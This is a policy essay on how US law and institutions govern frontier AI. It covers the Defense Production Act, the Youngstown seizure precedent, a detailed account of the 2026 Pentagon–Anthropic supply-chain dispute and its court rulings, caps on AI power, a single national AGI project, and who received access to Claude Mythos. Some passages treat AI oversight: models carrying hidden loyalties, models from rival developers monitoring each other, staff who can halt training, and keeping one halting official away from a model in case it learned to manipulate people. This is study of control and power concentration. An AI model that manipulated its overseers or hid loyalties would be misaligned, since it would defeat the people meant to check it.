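| Seizure | Control of the company or its models | Congress, in nearly all cases | The owners, in court, over both the seizure and the compensation |

When private companies own powerful AI, contracts usually set the terms on which the government uses it. Only the company and the government can enforce these contracts, and citizens often cannot read them. Licensing would require Congress to pass one of the bills now before it.

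The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order a private company to accept government contracts and fill them before its other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. Most of these powers are temporary. Congress renewed them in 2018 until September 2025, and they have since depended on further extensions. Congress can therefore end them by not renewing them, which is much easier than passing a law over the president's veto.

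No court has settled how far the Act applies to AI. An order could probably make a developer supply its existing model to the Pentagon before other customers. It is much less certain that an order could make the developer drop its terms of use or train a different version. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if the order is for an item the company does not supply. A developer could argue that its limits on use are part of its regular terms and that it does not make a model without them. The government could reply that the Act would be useless if suppliers could write their own exceptions.

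Another model, the contractor-run laboratory, dates from the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department owns Los Alamos and pays outside organisations to run it. A similar laboratory for frontier AI could compete with the private developers or, in a single state AI project, replace them. It would need money from Congress every year, so committees would regularly vote on its work. It would also need researchers willing to give up very high private-sector salaries.

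In 2025 the US government acquired shares in two companies without a vote in Congress on either deal. In August it took a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting promised grants into shares. It received no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier, when a Japanese company bought US Steel, the government obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a frontier AI developer could let a president influence who gets its best model without drawing much attention, and few people outside the company could object.

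### *Youngstown* and the limit on seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a weapons shortage and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress, and he returned them at once.

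Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more than the Court's own. He divided presidential acts into three categories:

- When Congress has authorised an act, the president's power is at its greatest, and a court will almost always uphold it.
- When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends on the circumstances.
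- When the act goes against Congress's wishes, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that Congress cannot limit.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such disputes, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected giving presidents a power of seizure.

A president who seized a frontier developer by decree would probably end up in the same category. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. But Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it covers software.

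If Congress passed a new law, the seizure would move into Jackson's first category, and the owners would be left mainly with a claim for compensation, which could be very large. According to Mint, Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value the company at $2 trillion, which is more than a third of what the federal government collects in a year.

Seizure might also achieve less than it did in 1952. Sawyer left the steel companies' managers in charge, and the mills kept making steel. A seized AI developer could keep running its current model, but if its researchers resigned, it would soon fall behind its competitors.

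### Anthropic's two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The fullest account of their dispute with the company is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Before the dispute, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

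In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

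On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The Pentagon's relations with Anthropic also suffered because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of President Maduro and the contractor as the software company Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

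Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a legal category meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

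Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and said that no military supplier could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

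Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

### The March injunction and the August judgment

Hegseth had used two laws. One, from 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Because only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under the 2018 law, Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one there and one in California.

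On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction in the California case that suspended the first designation and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order. At a hearing two days earlier, a government lawyer had said the worry was that Anthropic would alter its software so that it did not work as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). The armed forces were still relying heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran, according to the same article. The government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

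The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies during a war.

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on three grounds. The government had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment. It had imposed what amounted to a permanent ban without first giving the company notice and a chance to respond. And Hegseth had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed and acted arbitrarily.

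Lin based much of this on how little evidence the government produced. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company has no access to a model once the department has deployed it, and the government's lawyers eventually dropped the point. They argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's ongoing discussions about how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

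The company relied on *Youngstown* (1952) to argue that the president had no power to order every agency to drop its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. This matters for other suppliers because it means *Youngstown* protects what a company owns much better than it protects its sales to the government.

The Pentagon did not reinstate Claude. Michael responded to one of Lin's rulings by saying that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for saying this because the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

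### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which he considered enough to "manipulate" the product. The company could not reach models already in use, but he held that this did not matter because the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train. Katsas also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

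Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", which appears in a list with sabotage, must mean something deceptive or subversive, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security.

The decision could reach well beyond AI. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that a software company might now count as a supply chain risk if it can push updates or cut off a customer who has not paid. The decision also creates a problem for AI models trained to refuse unlawful orders. A developer that trained a military model to refuse such orders without the department's agreement would be restricting the model much as Anthropic did.

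The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, although the judges interpreted Hegseth's motives very differently. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies can still use Claude.

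Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the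 executive.

### What a refusal can achieve

Anthropic's experience shows that a company can do some things that other overseers cannot. It could refuse without permission. It could also sue because it had suffered a specific injury, whereas the Supreme Court turned away a taxpayer who challenged the CIA's secret budget because he had not. Anthropic won an injunction 17 days after filing and held off the widest measures for five months before the final judgment. The inspectors general Trump dismissed also persuaded a judge that he had broken the law, but they did not get their jobs back.

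The lawsuits also made public Hegseth's ultimatum, Michael's memo and the emails that contradict it. The department gave Anthropic its supporting documents only after the company sued. The 2010 law requires the secretary to explain such a designation to congressional committees, but Hegseth's letters to them did not say what milder measures he had considered. A judge who could demand the record learned more than the committees did from those letters.

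The company's supporters in court included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

But the courts were protecting Anthropic's rights, not the rights of people the Pentagon might watch or attack. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon could still do both with another company's model, as far as existing law permits.

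### The Pentagon's objection

The department's main argument is that military decisions should be made by officials who answer to the public. After the September ruling, Michael welcomed the prospect that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can remove Amodei. The country would not let an aircraft manufacturer choose which targets its planes may bomb. Anthropic accepted the principle in its public refusal, which said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

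Soldiers need to know that a system will work when they use it. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits, but that the department would have had to call the company for permission in real time. If he described the offer correctly, the military was right to reject it, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. A company that can change its terms or its next model may also gain influence over policy that no one decided to give it.

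These arguments are strongest against a supplier that wants a say in operations, and weaker against one that states its limits before signing and offers to leave if the customer finds them unacceptable. A manufacturer may decline to build a weapon, and the armed forces can then buy from another supplier. Lin made the same distinction when she wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier but not to punish one for criticising it.

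The phrase "all lawful uses" is also a weak limit, because government lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. Existing law may barely cover a new capability. Federal agencies have bought location data about Americans from commercial brokers without warrants, and an AI system could combine such data into a record of nearly everyone's movements. In February 2026, no statute set specific limits on AI for either of the uses that Anthropic refused, so any such limits had to come from the company or from the department itself.

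### Rivals, secrecy and dependence on the government

A company with good reasons to refuse the government may still achieve little if its competitors agree. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's agreement that week supported his claim. A refusal delays the government for about as long as it takes to switch models, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to switch. Developers could try to agree on common limits, but competitors who jointly refuse a customer risk breaking antitrust law.

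A company also has trouble enforcing the limits it does obtain. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If an agency had used Claude to watch a million Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a journalist or an insider. Training the model to refuse works even when the company cannot see the requests, but it is legally risky after the September ruling.

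Finally, the government can hurt a developer beyond the contract in dispute. Anthropic told the court that its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars if the measures took full effect, mostly because defence contractors would drop it. The export controls of June 2026 also hurt the company, and it warns investors in its prospectus that similar measures could follow. Anthropic survived, and its reported value rose above $900 billion after the ban. A smaller developer, or one that depended on government contracts, might have given in before the deadline.

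Some developers would also have less reason to refuse. A company that wants a government contract, a data centre permit or protection from foreign rivals gains from staying on good terms with the president. It may help the executive avoid other checks, as three telegraph companies once did for the NSA.

Congress could make refusals more useful without letting companies set policy. It could require the Defense Department to tell the armed services committees within days when a supplier refuses a use on safety or legal grounds, and to give both sides' reasons. It could also amend the 2018 law to require evidence of deception or hostile intent for a designation, as the 2010 law already does. The department could still dismiss a supplier it disagreed with, but it would find it harder to intimidate other suppliers into staying silent.

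## Should limits be set on how much AI power one actor can hold?

A concentration limit caps the share of AI capability, computing power or automated force that one person, agency or firm may control. It applies before the AI is used, while most other checks try to control how a government uses it. The United States has no such limit for AI. Congress could limit computing power, ownership of the leading developers, exclusive access to the strongest models, or the number of armed machines under one commander.

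### What a law could cap

Computing power is the easiest form of AI power to measure. Some laws already set rules for models whose training takes more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the government about plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. A cap would go further than these reporting rules and forbid any one organisation from exceeding a set amount of computing power, or a set share of the country's AI chips.

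Inspectors could enforce a cap by tracking chip sales and visiting data centres. They could also monitor each site's electricity use or rely on controls built into the chips. Researchers are studying these methods mainly for treaties between countries, but the methods would also work within one country.

A developer could evade the cap by splitting its work among affiliates, renting chips abroad or improving its methods. If training became six times as efficient each year, then after two years a company under a fixed cap could do what once took 36 times as much computing. Regulators could instead limit "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods, but they would depend on developers for much of the data. A cap on training would also not limit the power gained by running millions of copies of a finished model.

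The executive could concentrate AI by controlling computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets a president control the distribution of some essential supplies and facilities. A government project might take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is disputed whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

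Competition law already lets the Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general sue to stop a merger that would substantially reduce competition. A fixed cap on ownership would be simpler to apply, and banking offers a precedent. Since 1994 American law has barred most mergers across state lines that would give one bank more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. A bank may still pass 10 per cent by attracting customers. The law also exempts purchases of failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan Chase, already above the limit, to buy First Republic Bank in 2023.

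An exemption like this would matter for AI because ownership may become most concentrated after a crash. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals in a bust like those of the railways unless regulators act first. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets. That would prevent commercial rivals from acquiring them, but it would give the state control of two of about five frontier developers.

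Companies can also combine without a merger. In 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection for a licence to its models and hired most of its staff. Leading AI firms now want an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call this a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An exemption could help dominant firms keep out competitors. But depending on its wording, it might also protect developers that jointly refused a government demand, which antitrust law now makes risky.

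A limit on exclusive access would require a minimum number of parties to have access to a model. For example, Congress could forbid an agency from using a new model for more than 30 days before a congressional office and an outside auditor could test it. Developers' account records would show who had access and when it began. An agency could evade the rule by calling its model a prototype, or by asking the developer for a special version that its overseers never see. Forethought suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code computed from its weights, to reveal tampering. An auditor could use this code to check that its copy matched the agency's.

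Automated force is the hardest to cap. Congress sets the size of the armed forces each year in people, not machines. Forethought recommends that nobody command enough military AI to stage a coup, but gives no number. Since a few battalions can be enough for a coup, the cap would have to be far below the size of an army and fall as the machines improved. Software could make each machine obey only its assigned commander, and inspectors could count the machines. An officer might still hack a colleague's machines, or keep unarmed drones that technicians could arm in an afternoon.

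A cap on how much AI power one person can hold would limit generals much more than presidents. If Congress divided military AI systems equally among ten commanders, each would control a tenth, but the president could give orders to all ten. Congress could try to keep some systems outside federal command, as it does with the National Guard. The Guard normally answers to state governors, but a president can call it into federal service.

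### One national project or several

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every kind of thinking. Under the proposal, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, the executive branch could sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defense secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

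Despite its name, the recommendation does not require a single project, because the money could go to several competing companies. Neither of its two measures deals with oversight.

Congress has not created such a programme. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028. The nearest equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to combine the national laboratories' computers and data for scientific research, but it leaves frontier models to the companies.

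Security is one of the main arguments for a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. A single project would leave fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security.

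Concentrating development in a single project could also reduce racing. Competing developers have reason to neglect safety so that they can release models sooner, and in 2025 Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival pulled ahead. A single project could stop at a danger threshold without fear that another American developer would overtake it. Fewer teams would also be at risk of building a system nobody could control.

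Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions how large these gains would be. Regulation could slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because firms examine each other's products and want to look responsible. Merging all American computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a single American project might lose time to bureaucracy. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause.

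The security gain from a single project is uncertain too. It would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably attack it sooner and harder. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects together. The government could instead require strong security at several companies and help them provide it.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power:

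- Fewer outside experts would have the skill to notice a hidden loyalty or another abuse, and no competitor would have a motive to expose it.
- The project could keep its best systems to itself, because it would not need to sell them to stay ahead of a rival.
- It would work more closely with the president, who has time to supervise one project but not five.

Congress could write checks into a single AI project's charter, such as limits on lobbying or a duty to let other companies sell its models. But a later government could repeal those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good.

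The history of atomic energy supports part of this argument. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power over a state monopoly than any committee is likely to get over AI, yet it came to champion the programme. The security argument is a stronger case for government help with security than for a merger. The argument about racing depends on whether regulators could slow several companies at once, which nobody has tried.

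A large government programme need not be secret or military. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, points out that the Apollo moon programme was civilian and public, though it cost about the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project, around 0.4 per cent a year. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a joint project between governments, which would give allies a say.

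The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a precedent for requiring an ally's consent. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945. The promise was secret, and leading members of the Joint Committee were furious when they learned of it in 1947. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948. Requiring an ally's consent can therefore restrain a president, but Congress may see it as a loss of American control.

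### Would safety rules for a single project bind a president?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should merge AI development into one project, but asks how to make that project safer if it does. Her plan relies on reports, pauses and a powerful board.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders regularly, such as every three months, and whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. In 2025, the developers' own safety policies called for new tests after effective compute grew twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. Teams would also have to report immediately if a model showed any of a list of dangerous capabilities. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and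 a half hours to less than one.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present the board with evidence that it was safe.

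The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. It would have to approve each major step by more than a simple majority:

1. before the main training of a model begins
2. after that training, before engineers refine the model
3. before staff use the model inside the project
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

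These rules would bind engineers and managers much more firmly than a president. One model for the plan's board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse published the plan, and since that ruling the president could almost certainly dismiss members of such a board at will.

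However, dismissing the board's members would not necessarily let the project proceed. Each step needs the board's approval, so if the president dismissed every member, the work would legally have to stop until the Senate confirmed new ones. A president with a friendly Senate could soon replace them. A president who continued without approval would be defying a statute, the weakest legal position for a president under *Youngstown*, but a court could intervene only if somebody with the right to sue brought a case.

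Congress could strengthen the rule by funding only training runs that the board had approved. A criminal law bars officials from knowingly spending money without authority, though prosecutors have apparently never charged anyone under it. The funding condition would not depend on protecting anyone from dismissal.

The larger problem is the board's remit. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves the risk of concentrated power outside the paper's scope. A model that reliably did exactly what the president wanted could pass every checkpoint and then be used to monitor the president's opponents. The technical reports go to the board, executive officials, and the project's auditors and risk monitors, but not to Congress. Legislators might hear of problems through the Defense Department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, although Hastings-Woodhouse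 doubts that either has the necessary technical expertise.

The staff's power to halt training is perhaps the most useful part against a president. It would let people far down the hierarchy gain time, as South Korean officers did when they delayed the helicopters in December 2024. But it would not stop the use of a finished model, and it would matter less as AI took over the engineers' work.

### Buying from several suppliers

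Even without a merger, the government can become dependent on one company. Forethought recommends that the armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, so that one developer's hidden flaw or loyalty could not affect every system. Models from different companies could also monitor each other. These safeguards work only if the companies are independent, but two suppliers may use the same cloud provider, or one may own part of the other. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic.

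A simple calculation shows why independence matters. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose an agency uses four suppliers, and each would expose an abuse with probability 0.3. If they act independently, all four stay silent with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The probability that at least one exposes the abuse is therefore

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76.

If all four yield to the same pressure, either all of them speak or none does, and the probability stays at 0.3. The real probability is probably somewhere in between, because American developers compete with each other but face the same export controls and the same Pentagon demand for "any lawful use".

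The example also assumes that every supplier can see the abuse. But an agency could use only one company's model for its most questionable work, and even that company often cannot see what the agency does. If each of four independent suppliers had only a 0.05 chance of exposing the abuse, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 0.19.

Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to block the government by refusing. If each supplier had a 30 per cent chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that four independent suppliers would all refuse is less than 1 per cent (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed this pattern, since OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours. With several suppliers, a government's abuse is more likely to be exposed, but the government is also more likely to find a company willing to help with it.

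### Giving overseers the same models

Legislators, judges and auditors could use the executive's own models to test what officials tell them. Forethought would vary the access by capability:

- Tools for planning and strategy should normally be public. If that is too dangerous, representatives of all parties and outside auditors should still have them.
- Hacking tools should go first to people who protect critical systems, and several parties should monitor their use.
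- Tools for AI research should be available to a developer's employees and auditors, so that they can look for hidden loyalties.
- Military tools should stay within a small group, but several government bodies should oversee their development and use.

A congressional office could use such access to check whether a model is as reliable as the Pentagon claims, and the surveillance court could rerun a model's decisions. Both would need their own computing power, and an agency might still refuse to share a version it had trained on secret data.

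Congress also needs access that the executive cannot cancel. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, negotiated terms that let the legislative and judicial branches buy Claude too, according to GSA (2025). Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that the agency ended that agreement after Trump's ban on Anthropic in February 2026. Judge Lin's injunction made the agency restore the earlier arrangements a month later, according to GSA (2026). A dispute between Anthropic and the executive had therefore also removed terms available to Congress and the courts. Congress could avoid this by signing its own contracts with developers.

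### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

No law determined who would get access to Claude Mythos Preview when it was released in April 2026, so Anthropic chose. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company offered the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software first, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) describe what parts of the government received.

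| Group | What it had by mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|
| 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase | Access |
| More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software | Access |
| NSA | Access |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Reportedly, access for testing |
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | A briefing, but reportedly not full access |
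| House Homeland Security Committee | A live demonstration by Anthropic |
| Leaders of the Senate intelligence committee | A briefing from the head of the NSA |

Anthropic chose which companies got access to its Mythos model. Federal agencies had to negotiate with Anthropic for access, even though the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The agency that breaks codes was using the model, while the agency that helps protect banks and power plants lacked full access. Legislators saw what Anthropic and an agency using the model chose to show them, and the reports do not indicate that any committee could test it.

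In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to its Mythos model, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security. One source also said that more users would use up computing power and could hamper the government's own use of the model, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint". If the source was right, officials were partly protecting their own access at the expense of companies that wanted to repair their software.

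Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project on 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others. The first participants had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week after the expansion, the company released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the public.

The executive then intervened through export controls. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and a newer model, Mythos 5. To comply, the company shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to a news report posted by Rep. Liccardo's office, Amazon, a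 launch partner, had told the government that its researchers might have found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

Some banks and technology firms kept access to the older Mythos Preview during the shutdown, according to OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and a few days later it allowed the public to use Fable. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release.

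Within three months, the power to choose had moved from a company to the executive without a vote in Congress or published criteria. Neither choice was obviously unreasonable. Anthropic favoured organisations whose software many people depend on, and the government had a duty to take a warning about hacking seriously. But an organisation left off the list had nowhere to appeal. The June order could also have cut off foreign overseers, since Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards. Anthropic asked for a process set by statute that would let the government block unsafe releases on transparent and technical grounds.

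### The cost of more holders

Every additional holder brings another chance of theft or misuse. In April Anthropic was already investigating possible unauthorised access to Mythos, according to Futurism. Suppose each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of letting a model leak. The chance of at least one leak in a given year is then about 4 per cent with four holders, 39 per cent with 50 and 87 per cent with 200.

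The benefit grows more slowly. In the earlier example, doubling the number of independent suppliers from four to eight would raise the chance of exposing an abuse from 76 to 94 per cent, and further suppliers would add little. A handful of holders would be enough if the only aim were to watch the government. Repairing the world's software requires many more, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the most advanced tools.

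The kind of access matters as much as the number of holders. The companies in Anthropic's programme used Mythos over the internet and did not receive its weights, so Anthropic could cut off any company that misused it. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. Auditors and legislators could run most of their tests through a similar service. But if the agency they were investigating ran the service, it could watch their questions or cut off their access, so another body would have to host it.

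Secrecy also loses value as other developers catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. Once they do, withholding Mythos from a congressional auditor would do little to stop hackers, who could use a competitor's model. Sharing a model is riskiest when it is new, which is also when the executive has the largest advantage over its overseers. Congress could give a few cleared auditors access from the first day and add other holders as similar models appear.
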